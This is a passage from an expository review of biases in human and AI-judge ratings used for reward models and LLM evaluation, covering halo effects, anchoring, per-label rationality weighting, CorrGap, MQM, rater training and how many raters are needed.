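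### Varying the assumed rationality of raters

Style control corrects the scores after people have voted. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a correction inside the training of the reward model. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with one more number, β, which describes how reliably raters choose the higher-scoring answer:

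P(A beats B) = logistic(β × (score A − score B))

If β is 0, raters choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the answer with the higher score. Developers normally use the same β for every label.

Changing the single value of β doesn't stop the biased answer from scoring higher. If raters choose a biased answer over a correct one 75% of the time, β times the difference in scores has to equal about 1.10. The biased answer therefore leads by 1.10 when β = 1 and by 2.20 when β = 0.5.

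Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own β. An AI judge reads the request, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the probability at which a label loses half its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around θ. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore got a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05, so the method nearly discarded labels that the judge rated as biased.

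Suppose three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If the two answers start with equal scores, each label shifts the scores towards the answer it favours, in proportion to its β. The correct answer ends up ahead only if the β of each biased label is less than a third of the β of the correct one. Values of 0.05 and 0.95 easily meet this condition.

In the larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases from Malberg and colleagues' collection. They excluded stereotyping, which left 29 biases, and reduced each case to a correct and a biased answer. The researchers simulated biased raters instead of using people, marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table shows how often the trained model answered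 new cases correctly. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Same β for all labels (β = 1) | Separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column shows that a majority of biased labels can make a trained model give the biased answer almost every time. This happened in the second row, where only three-quarters of the labels were biased, because training favours whichever answer scores higher, however small the lead. Other fixed values of β did no better, nor did random ones.

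When each label had its own β, the model scored 25 percentage points higher after training than before, even with three biased labels for every correct one. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by only half a point. With a different model, Qwen3 8B, the share of correct answers rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. In a smaller experiment on a dataset of 205 questions, the result was 49.2% with separate β values and about 10% without them. That experiment had only 21 test questions, and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

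The method depends heavily on how reliably the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 percentage point. Horter and colleagues used 20 cases of each bias with known answers to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those biases. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

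In a further test, the judge's scores reflected only whether the situation might cause a bias, not whether the chosen answer showed one. The model's share of correct answers in the smaller experiment fell to 9.4%, which suggests that the method works because the judge assesses the answer. A developer with such a judge could instead drop the labels it rates as unreliable, or replace them with its own choices. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so we can't tell whether varying β works better than dropping or replacing labels.

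It is also unclear how the method would handle ordinary preference labels, because each case in these experiments had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. When a rater chooses the longer of two accurate answers, the judge can't determine whether he wanted the extra detail or was only impressed by it. Discounting his choice could remove a real preference, just as style control can remove real quality. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defend doing so only where psychologists have long established that people choose less rationally.

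## Whether AI judges show the same errors

Developers commonly check AI judges by their agreement with human raters, which rewards a judge for copying human mistakes. According to Sunkavalli, researchers in automatic essay scoring mainly ask about this agreement. In the earlier worked example, a judge that copied the raters' mixture of accuracy and fluency would correlate perfectly with the average of a large panel, while one that measured accuracy perfectly would correlate with it at only 0.96.

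An AI judge may have learned an error from human labels, or it may make a similar error for some other reason. Better human labels could fix the first kind of error but might not fix the second.

### How CorrGap works

Haoyuan Li and Snigdha Chaturvedi introduce a measure called CorrGap in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. CorrGap uses texts that people have already scored on several dimensions, so nobody has to edit a text to change just one quality.

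Suppose human raters give two summaries a 4 for relevance. The first is about equally good in every other respect, while the second is badly written. If coherence and fluency influence an AI judge's relevance scores, the judge will probably score the second summary too low. Its relevance scores should therefore match the human scores less closely for texts whose quality is uneven, like the second summary, than for texts like the first.

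To find the uneven texts, Li and Chaturvedi convert the human scores to percentiles, because people use the scale differently for different dimensions. For each text, they take the distance between its percentile on the target dimension and its average percentile on the others. They then compare texts with the same human score on the target. The half with the larger distances goes into the uneven group and the other half into the even group, so both groups contain the same mix of target scores. The measure is the difference in the judge's accuracy:

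CorrGap = |correlation with human scores in the even group − correlation with human scores in the uneven group|

If the correlations are 0.50 and 0.30, CorrGap is 0.20, or 20 points. As a check, the researchers applied the measure to FactScore, a method that splits a summary into small factual claims and looks for support for each one in the article. Style can do little to affect its scores. FactScore's CorrGap for consistency was 5 to 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant, while ordinary AI judges using the same three models had gaps of 12 to 22 points.

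### Results on four datasets

The table shows the average CorrGap for ten AI judges that wrote an analysis before giving each score. GPT-5.4 mini had the best combination of accuracy and low CorrGap.

| Dataset | CorrGap, range over ten judges | CorrGap, GPT-5.4 mini | Dimensions with a significant gap, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 20–30 | 20.3 | 4 of 4 |
| Topical-Chat (conversations) | 9–17 | 9.0 | 1 of 4 |
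| HANNA (stories) | 8–13 | 11.4 | 5 of 6 |
| OpinSummEval (summaries of reviews) | 11–28 | 19.5 | 3 of 4 |

Wherever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate on the uneven texts, as we would expect if other qualities were influencing its scores. Larger models were generally more accurate but didn't reliably have smaller gaps. The gap also varied by dimension. Averaged over three judges, it was 34 points for fluency in SummEval but 1.5 for how engaging a reply was in Topical-Chat.

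Part of each figure reflects chance rather than an influence between dimensions, because CorrGap can't be negative and random differences between the groups push it above zero. OpinSummEval contains only 140 texts, and I estimate that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points on it. A low CorrGap can also mean that a judge is inaccurate. A judge that assigned scores at random would have almost no gap, because its correlation would be near zero in both groups. The lowest average in the study, 11.9 points, came from a small Llama model whose scores were among the least accurate.

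### Whether the human scores are sound

A gap could also come from the human scores. To check this, Li and Chaturvedi compared how well the human raters agreed in the two groups. They reasoned that other qualities would influence each rater differently, so a strong influence would have made the raters agree much less on the uneven texts. Agreement was similar in both groups, so they concluded that the human scores were less likely to be affected.

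Their test can detect a halo effect that is stronger in some raters than in others. Suppose an answer has fluency of +2 and accuracy of −1, and two raters give fluency weights of 0.1 and 0.4 in the accuracy mark, with the remaining weight on accuracy. Their marks would be −0.7 and +0.2, though they would agree on an answer whose fluency and accuracy were equal. But raters who all give fluency the same weight, as in the earlier worked example, would agree on both answers. Similar agreement on even and uneven answers is therefore evidence against a halo that varies between raters, but not against one they share.

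Grouping the texts this way makes a shared halo even harder to find. A strong halo makes a text's human scores more similar, which can put the text in the even group. The method may then treat the texts with the most distorted scores as easy.

Random errors in the human scores cause another problem. If a summary has a high mark for relevance and low marks for everything else, the relevance mark is more likely than usual to be too high by chance, in which case a good judge would disagree with it. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.6, and random error makes up a third of the variance in both the human scores and the judge's. Even if the judge ignores the second quality completely, its scores correlate with the human ones at about 0.71 in the even group and 0.62 in the uneven group. That is a gap of about 8 points in Kendall's tau, the study's measure of accuracy.

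The agreement test doesn't rule this out either. When errors are normally distributed, the error in an average is independent of how far the raters disagreed. Li and Chaturvedi also tested CorrGap on simulated judges, but they made these judges by adding noise to the human scores, so the judges shared every human error. The FactScore result is better evidence that the measure works, though it covers only one dimension of one dataset.

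Errors of this kind could explain much of the gap on HANNA and Topical-Chat, but probably not the whole gap on SummEval, which is two to four times as large as the one in my example. The SummEval results are therefore fairly good evidence that AI judges let one quality affect their scores for another.

CorrGap can't show that the judges learned this from people, because it detects influences that the human scores don't already contain. If a judge copied the human scores exactly, including their halo, its correlation with them would be 1 in both groups and its CorrGap would be zero.

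### Telling a judge to ignore other qualities

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge what to ignore. Li and Chaturvedi gave three judges the definitions of the other dimensions and told them not to base the score on those dimensions. They also asked for all the scores at once and told the judges to assess each dimension independently.

Their own method, DimCheck, edits the judge's reasoning. When a judge assesses the relevance of a summary, it may write that the summary is disjointed, a point about coherence. DimCheck has the model go through the other dimensions one at a time and delete any evidence that belongs to them and not to relevance. The judge then gives a new score based on the edited reasoning. The table shows the average CorrGap over the four datasets.

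| Judge | One dimension at a time | With an instruction to ignore the others | All dimensions at once | DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 13.9 |

The plain instruction made almost no difference. DimCheck reduced the gap by 10 to 15% and left accuracy about the same. In a small check of 60 pairs of analyses, human raters mostly agreed with DimCheck about which analysis in each pair contained more irrelevant evidence.

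DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of the judges' analyses, depending on the model, but this changed only 8 to 10% of the scores. One likely reason is that the judge can still read the original text. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what determines the score, much as the Michigan students' accounts left out their liking for the teacher. Editing the analyses also added about two hours to the 20 minutes that scoring took on SummEval, although a smaller model trained to do the editing cut the editing time to about 20 minutes.

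### An audit of 12 essay judges

Sunkavalli compared AI judges directly with trained human raters on 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 were English essays from a collection called ASAP. Twelve models from four providers scored the essays, generally three times each, though one model became unavailable before the English part.

The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used language models extensively for data collection, analysis and drafting. He fixed his hypotheses before collecting the data and lists his departures from the plan, but the only evidence of when he wrote the plan is his own records. He also reports several results that went against his hypotheses, which makes the work more credible.

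He measured halo with the residual index described earlier, which relies on a many-facet Rasch model. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged .264, ranging from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

The planned comparison used trained raters who had scored two sets of ASAP essays on separate traits. Their halo index was between .00 and .07 on the first set and .26 on the second, with a combined baseline of .148. The AI judges' average was .116 above that baseline, just over the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. This suggested that AI judges showed a stronger halo effect than trained people.

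But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competences, while the people had scored English essays on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the same two sets of ASAP essays on the same traits, and fitted one model to people and judges together. The result reversed:

| Essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
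| ASAP set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had a higher index than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The result was similar for the Brazilian essays, where the human scores had an index of .48, higher than all but one of the judges' indices. However, those human scores came from correction websites that didn't identify the raters, so they are a weaker standard.

The human figures on ASAP rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, although the marks hadn't changed. The Rasch model's weakness could explain the rise. With only two people in the model, it treats any impression they share as part of the essay's quality, so the impression doesn't appear in the residuals. If 11 judges who lack that impression are added, it shifts a simple average of all 13 raters by only two-thirteenths of its size. Most of the impression then stays in the people's residuals and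 raises their index.

That shared impression could be correct. If the two people noticed real strengths that all the judges missed, their residuals would be positive on several traits, and the index would count this as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and says he ran the check only after seeing the first result and might not have run it if the planned test had clearly failed. The audit gives no good reason to think that AI judges have more halo than trained raters, but it doesn't show that they have less.

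The difference in severity is much clearer. On the Brazilian exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points higher than humans did, and the harshest scored them 189 points lower. On the ASAP essays, average scores from the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two trained raters. Two raters will usually differ less than the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges, but the standard deviation across the judges was also 8 to 15 times the figure implied by the human pair.

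Agreement statistics hardly revealed this, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes 100 points off every essay. All 12 judges' scores correlated with the Brazilian human scores at between .47 and .56. A new version of a model can also shift the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that changed versions halfway through the year would see marks fall sharply even if the essays were no worse.

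### One call for each dimension

Sunkavalli also tested a simple remedy, asking for each of the five marks in a separate call to the model. Across six inexpensive judges and 125 essays, the median index fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. This test wasn't part of the original plan.

Part of the fall in the index could come from extra noise. Each call is sampled separately, which adds unrelated random errors to the marks and lowers their correlations even when the halo effect stays the same. The lower index therefore doesn't prove that the marks became more accurate.

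Li and Chaturvedi found a less consistent benefit. Compared with scoring all dimensions at once, scoring one at a time clearly lowered Qwen's CorrGap, made little difference to Llama's and slightly raised Gemma's. CorrGap and Sunkavalli's index respond to different effects. If a model gives all its marks in one call, its first mark can influence the next, which would raise Sunkavalli's index. Separate calls prevent this, but a judge asked only about relevance still reads the clumsy prose, which can affect its mark. CorrGap can detect that influence, and it was still substantial in judges that scored one dimension at a time.

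### Famous names

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an endorsement affects an AI judge's choice. The researchers asked an LLM to act as an investor and choose which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed "this model". Kazemi, one of the researchers, served as the unknown name.

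Compared with Kazemi's name, Thiel's shifted the result by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2. Each figure comes from 20 runs on the same pair of business models, so we can't tell how large the effect would be for other pairs. The sentence was otherwise identical, which matters because, in a separate test, restructuring the clauses of the question shifted the result by 8 to 28 points compared with other versions meant to be equivalent.

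Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect because fame influences a judgement of business quality. But they asked which business was more likely to succeed, and a rich, well-connected backer can help a business succeed, so an investor who considered the backer wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake. The same shift would be much better evidence of a halo effect if the question were how well the descriptions were written.

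The researchers attribute the effect to the model's knowledge of famous people and don't trace it to human ratings. A model could learn from ordinary news articles that Thiel's investments often do well. The effect resembles the way a doctor's name influences people's ratings of medical advice, but this similarity doesn't show that the model learned it from raters.

### Earlier scores

In many automated systems, a judge scores an answer, another model revises it, and a judge scores it again. The second request may include the first score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether including the first score affects the second judgement. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and used one fixed answer for each. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold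 for acceptance.

In some cases, the researchers gave the judge only the task, answer and rubric. In others, they also told it that the answer was a revision and gave it the attempt number and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below 3.99. The table shows the difference this information made across about 185,000 valid responses.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
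|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The averages are less certain than they look from the number of responses, because all the responses concern the same 20 answers. For Claude, the plausible range for the drop is 0.25 to 1.14.

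Anchoring should pull a new score towards the old one, so an earlier score of 1 should lower it more than an earlier score of 3.9 does. In a closer test of GPT-4.1, this happened with one summary, where each extra point on the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. With one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but it made almost no difference how low the earlier score was. The judge may have scored that piece lower because it was told that an earlier attempt had failed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number shown with it.

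It is reasonable for a judge to take a failed attempt into account, since an earlier low score is normally some evidence about quality, and these judges had no way to detect that the scores were random. But the system's designer usually wants an independent second opinion, which a judge that has seen the first score doesn't give.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing campaign messages that people had sorted into three categories by whether they followed the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. For the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. These results show error more clearly than the drop in scores does, because the model's answers can be checked against human labels.

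A warning to disregard the earlier judgement worked in one test and failed in another. With the warning, the wrong labels made no difference to overall accuracy on the 219 messages. On the summary, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new score, but the new score still dropped by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the earlier score out of the request is more dependable.

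These results resemble those of Schroeder and colleagues, whose human raters adopted most of the labels a model suggested. The tasks are too different to compare the sizes of the effects.

### Scores that don't follow the rubric

Some inconsistencies in AI judges' scores have no obvious connection to a general impression of the response. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines changes to the order of the rubric, the labels used for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer. Even slight changes to the instructions can lead a judge to score the same response differently.

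*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measures how well an AI judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall verdicts. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to difficult requests, these scores left more than 90% of the variation in one DeepSeek judge's verdicts unexplained. The paper also reports correlations above .93 between most criteria.

A strong halo would produce correlations that high, though some of the correlation may be true halo, since a correct answer is often also complete. The unexplained variation in the verdicts suggests a different problem, because if one general impression determined both the separate marks and the verdict, the marks would predict the verdict well. When they don't, the judge may be relying on something outside the rubric, or its verdicts may be partly random.

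### Inherited errors and similar errors

None of these experiments traced a judge's error to human labels. They compared already trained judges with people or with themselves, so they can show only that the errors are similar. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) has the same limitation. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that it found both people and AI judges favoured answers with signs of authority or an attractive presentation.

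The better evidence that models inherit errors from human judgements comes from studies that traced how those judgements affected models trained on them, such as Sharma and colleagues' work on sycophancy and Kern and colleagues' work on labelling forms. But those models learned from particular sets of labels, while most of the judges in this section are general language models that learned from many sources.

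Sunkavalli roughly halved the halo index by asking for each mark in a separate call, without changing the judges' training or the essays. This is a reason to doubt that copying human labels explains the whole effect. A language model writes its answer in order, so when it gives five marks in one call, the first four are part of the input for the fifth. That could make the marks more alike even if the human labels in its training data had no halo.

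## What reduces impression-driven errors in human ratings

Sunkavalli asked AI judges for each mark in a separate call. The equivalent for people is to give each rater one dimension, or to have one rater mark all the answers for accuracy and come back later to mark fluency. Using separate raters keeps the marks more independent, because a single rater can remember the impression from the first pass. It also costs more, since four dimensions take four readings of each answer instead of one. The results of Lai, Wolfe and Vickers support this design, but it doesn't remove any halo that comes from the prose itself.

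### What the rater sees, and when

Hiding who wrote an answer takes almost no effort and removes the effect of the name, which Reis and colleagues found to be small for medical advice. However, raters who know a model's style may still recognise its answers by their lists or cheerful openings.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the tasks and, in side-by-side comparisons, shuffling which model appears as answer A. Raters may still favour whatever they see first, but this no longer helps one model in particular.

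Raters can also record their own label before they see a suggested one, to avoid the anchoring found in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. The dataset then keeps an independent judgement along with any correction that the suggestion prompts. Raters have to look at each item a second time, but the suggestions in that experiment saved no time anyway. Labelling first doesn't help with an impression that the item itself creates.

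Clearer instructions remove confusion between rating dimensions, which can be mistaken for a halo effect. Elangovan and colleagues cite an example from Pradhan and colleagues: even asking whether a picture contains a dog raises the question of whether wolves, half-hidden dogs and dogs that aren't real animals count. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers pick out ambiguous items before the main labelling begins, so that the designer can label them and add them to the instructions.

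### Scores, choices and rankings

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six evaluation methods at the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Four produced numbers: scoring each text, choosing between two texts, picking the best and worst of four texts, and answering yes or no to whether a text met a criterion. The other two were interviews and written comments.

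Everyone judged the same eight texts, which answered a question about the organisation's listening tests. The researchers had chosen one good and one bad output from each of four language models. They then estimated how many participants each method would need for a reliable result and what that would cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Average time per participant | Participants and cost to compare the eight texts | Participants and cost to compare the four models |
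|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each text | 26 minutes | 13, €69 | 32, €169 |
| Yes or no | 33 minutes | 160, €1,044 | 382, €2,492 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 153, €1,170 | 285, €2,179 |
| Choosing between two | 61 minutes | 187, €2,297 | 299, €3,673 |

Scoring appears to require far fewer resources, but the researchers interviewed only 20 participants, five per method. If those were all the participants, the effect sizes behind these estimates are very rough. GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral 7B last under all four methods. Luminous Base ranked second and Llama 2 third when participants chose between two texts, but their order was reversed under the other three methods.

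The study offers little guidance on the halo effect. Participants judged the texts on several qualities, from correctness to readability, so a general impression could affect every answer under any of the methods. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim, which probably makes raters rely more on a first impression.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

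For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to highlight the errors in a translation, up to five per segment, and to give each one a category (such as accuracy, fluency or style) and a severity. Their scheme is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU projects. A minor error adds 1 point to the score and a major one adds 5. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. A lower total is better.

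Suppose one translation of a sentence about Marie Curie reads beautifully but changes 1911 to 1903, while another has the right date and three minor grammatical errors. Under MQM, the first gets 5 penalty points and the second gets 3, so the accurate translation ranks higher. A rater giving one mark for overall quality could easily prefer the first. MQM also makes it harder to mark a text down out of vague dislike, because the rater has to point to an error.

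Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to entries in WMT 2020, a machine translation competition, and to human translations of the same texts. They also collected scores on a plain scale from 0 to 6, separately from crowdworkers and from a different group of professionals. The table shows the ranks of some of the ten translations in each language pair, where 1 is best.

| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
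|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human (A) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese to English, human (B) | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese to English, DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The human translation from Chinese ranked last of the nine that WMT rated in the original ratings, but second of ten under MQM. Professionals using the plain scale produced almost the same ranking as MQM, which suggests that MQM was not the main reason for the change. Their ranking differed from the MQM one in the order of one pair of systems for German and only by a tie for English. Crowdworkers using the same plain scale disagreed with MQM on 4 of the 45 pairs for German and 18 of the 45 for English.

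The choice of raters therefore seems to have affected the rankings more than the choice of method did. Each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, so some of the crowd's disagreement is noise. Freitag and colleagues also suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. This would explain why crowdworkers ranked the human paraphrase, which linguists had deliberately made less literal, below two machine translations.

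MQM may matter more for individual items. The professionals' plain scores for individual segments had a Kendall's tau correlation of only about 0.5 with the MQM scores. Someone who needs a label for each item, for instance to train a model, could get quite different data from the two methods.

Freitag and colleagues didn't measure halo, but one of their results is encouraging. The eTranslation system ranked first among the machines on fluency in German but only seventh of ten on accuracy, a difference that a strong halo would tend to hide. However, asking raters to mark errors doesn't ensure that they notice them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers used an error checklist and still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

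MQM is expensive because it needs many ratings from professionals. Freitag and colleagues estimate that closely matching their full ranking of systems (an expected tau of 0.9) takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. They used a fixed number of ratings more efficiently by taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

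It also helps if the same person rates every system's version of a sentence. The harshest German rater gave 45% more error points than the most lenient, but each rater marked all ten versions of a document, so a rater's harshness affected all the systems alike.

MQM has since become the usual standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality at WMT, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). In 2022, 11 professional translators marked the German and Chinese data, and four others marked the Russian data. Agreement between pairs of raters in the 2021 study was only 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese, but this was better than with other methods.

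### Checking one claim at a time

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts when raters judge whether it is true or complete. If a rater sees only the statement "Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1911", the elegant paragraph it came from can't influence the rating. Of the remedies here, this one most directly reduces the effect of fluency, if someone first rewrites the claims in plain words.

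Elangovan and colleagues don't test the method, but *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested judging long summaries in small units. In one comparison, the standard deviation between annotators' faithfulness scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. The annotators agreed more, but that could happen without any reduction in a halo they share.

Checking claims takes time, because each one may need its own source. It can also miss what an answer leaves out, since an answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. A claim can also change meaning out of context, like "It holds 1.7 litres" in the earlier example, so whoever splits the answer has to name the subject in each claim.

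### Experts, training and warnings

Experts know more and may also check more carefully. In Wu and Aji's comparisons, experts penalised major factual errors far more heavily than crowdworkers did. But experts can differ widely in their standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. One gave 170 answers a 4 for keeping proper boundaries, and another gave 163 of those answers a 2.

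The harsher expert also gave the highest marks for how severe and how likely any harm would be, where a high mark is bad. The expert could have applied a strict but coherent clinical standard, or a general dislike of the answers could have influenced every mark, but a habit of choosing low numbers can't explain the pattern. Severity and likelihood marks correlated at .914, so the experts hardly separated two questions that are different in principle.

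Training is meant to give raters a shared standard. In frame-of-reference training, which comes from staff appraisal, a trainer explains each dimension and shows examples of good, average and poor performance. The raters then rate practice cases and compare their ratings with experts' ratings. In Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, the average gain in accuracy was about 0.8 standard deviations. In an updated review by Roch and colleagues in 2012, it was about 0.5.

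Those gains are substantial but come mainly from laboratory studies of people judging performance at work, so they are only a rough guide to what training would do for raters of AI answers. The training takes hours of paid time per rater, and someone has to prepare the practice cases. If the experts who mark those cases are too generous to fluent answers, all the raters they train will learn the same error.

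Training raters to avoid halo has a worse record. Bernardin and Pence (1980) taught raters to avoid errors such as halo and leniency, and found that their ratings became less accurate. Raters can follow such training by giving different marks for different qualities, whether or not the qualities differ. The resulting lower correlations between marks would look like an improvement when measured by the halo indices that Murphy and colleagues criticised.

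Warning raters about the halo effect is easy, but a warning alone doesn't seem to work. In *The Halo Effect Revisited*, Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) tested whether people who know about the effect can resist it, and found that it persisted. This fits the Michigan students' denials, since people can hardly correct for an influence they don't think they are under.

### Two checklists for designers

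Draws and colleagues (2021) wrote *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* for people who design labelling tasks. Each of its 12 items, adapted from business psychology, covers a bias that might affect the workers, such as anchoring or the halo effect. They demonstrated the checklist on a task in which workers labelled the viewpoints in search results, but the demonstration does not show how much the checklist improves the labels.

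ConSiDERS, the framework of Elangovan and colleagues, covers more than bias. Its six headings are consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that can distinguish between models, user experience, responsible AI and scalability. Elangovan and colleagues do not test its recommendations as a whole.

Separate studies support some of the advice. Beck and colleagues' work on item order supports shuffling, and Schroeder and colleagues' experiment supports guarding against anchoring. The evidence for splitting answers into small units concerns agreement more than accuracy.

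Elangovan and colleagues also suggest asking the same person to rate an item more than once. They cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon after, and note that ratings in the middle of a scale are the least stable. The methods for combining repeated ratings come from product recommendation, so their value for judging AI answers is uncertain.

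They also recommend measuring both what people achieve with a system and what they like. In an older experiment they describe, people preferred a two-level menu but worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. Performance tests don't rely on impressions, but they require a working system.

### How many raters to use

Korn and Welty argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They summarise a simulation by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes in full.

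The simulation compares two imaginary models. Model A gives answers with the same probabilities as the human raters, and model B's probabilities are partly noise. The researchers fitted the human answers to real datasets, then varied the total number of ratings and the number of raters per item to find the fewest ratings needed to reliably detect that B was worse. The table gives the results when noise made up 30% of B's probabilities.

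| Dataset | Total ratings, comparing majority votes | Raters per item | Total ratings, comparing the full spread of answers | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

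For majority votes, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. The advice to use more than ten applies mainly to developers who want a model to reproduce the full range of human opinion. Even then, the largest numbers in the table are hardly practical, because a test with 240 raters per tweet and 250 ratings in total would contain only one tweet. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for comparing the full spread of ratings was between one and eight.

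Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many measures based on numerical scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that still more ratings are needed when the analysis allows for differences in how individual raters behave. That analysis needs a persistent identifier for each rater, which public datasets often leave out.

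All these calculations concern repeatability. Model A is better in the simulation because it responds as people do, so if people overrate fluent answers, a model that also overrates them counts as correct. Adding raters makes the comparison more repeatable, but averaging their ratings does not remove a halo effect they share, as the section on measurement showed.

### Correcting the marks afterwards

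Developers who already have ratings can try to remove rater errors statistically, much as style control does for leaderboards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of each article.

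Their version of the model estimates both severity and centrality, a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. One rater stood out for centrality, and several were consistently lenient or severe.

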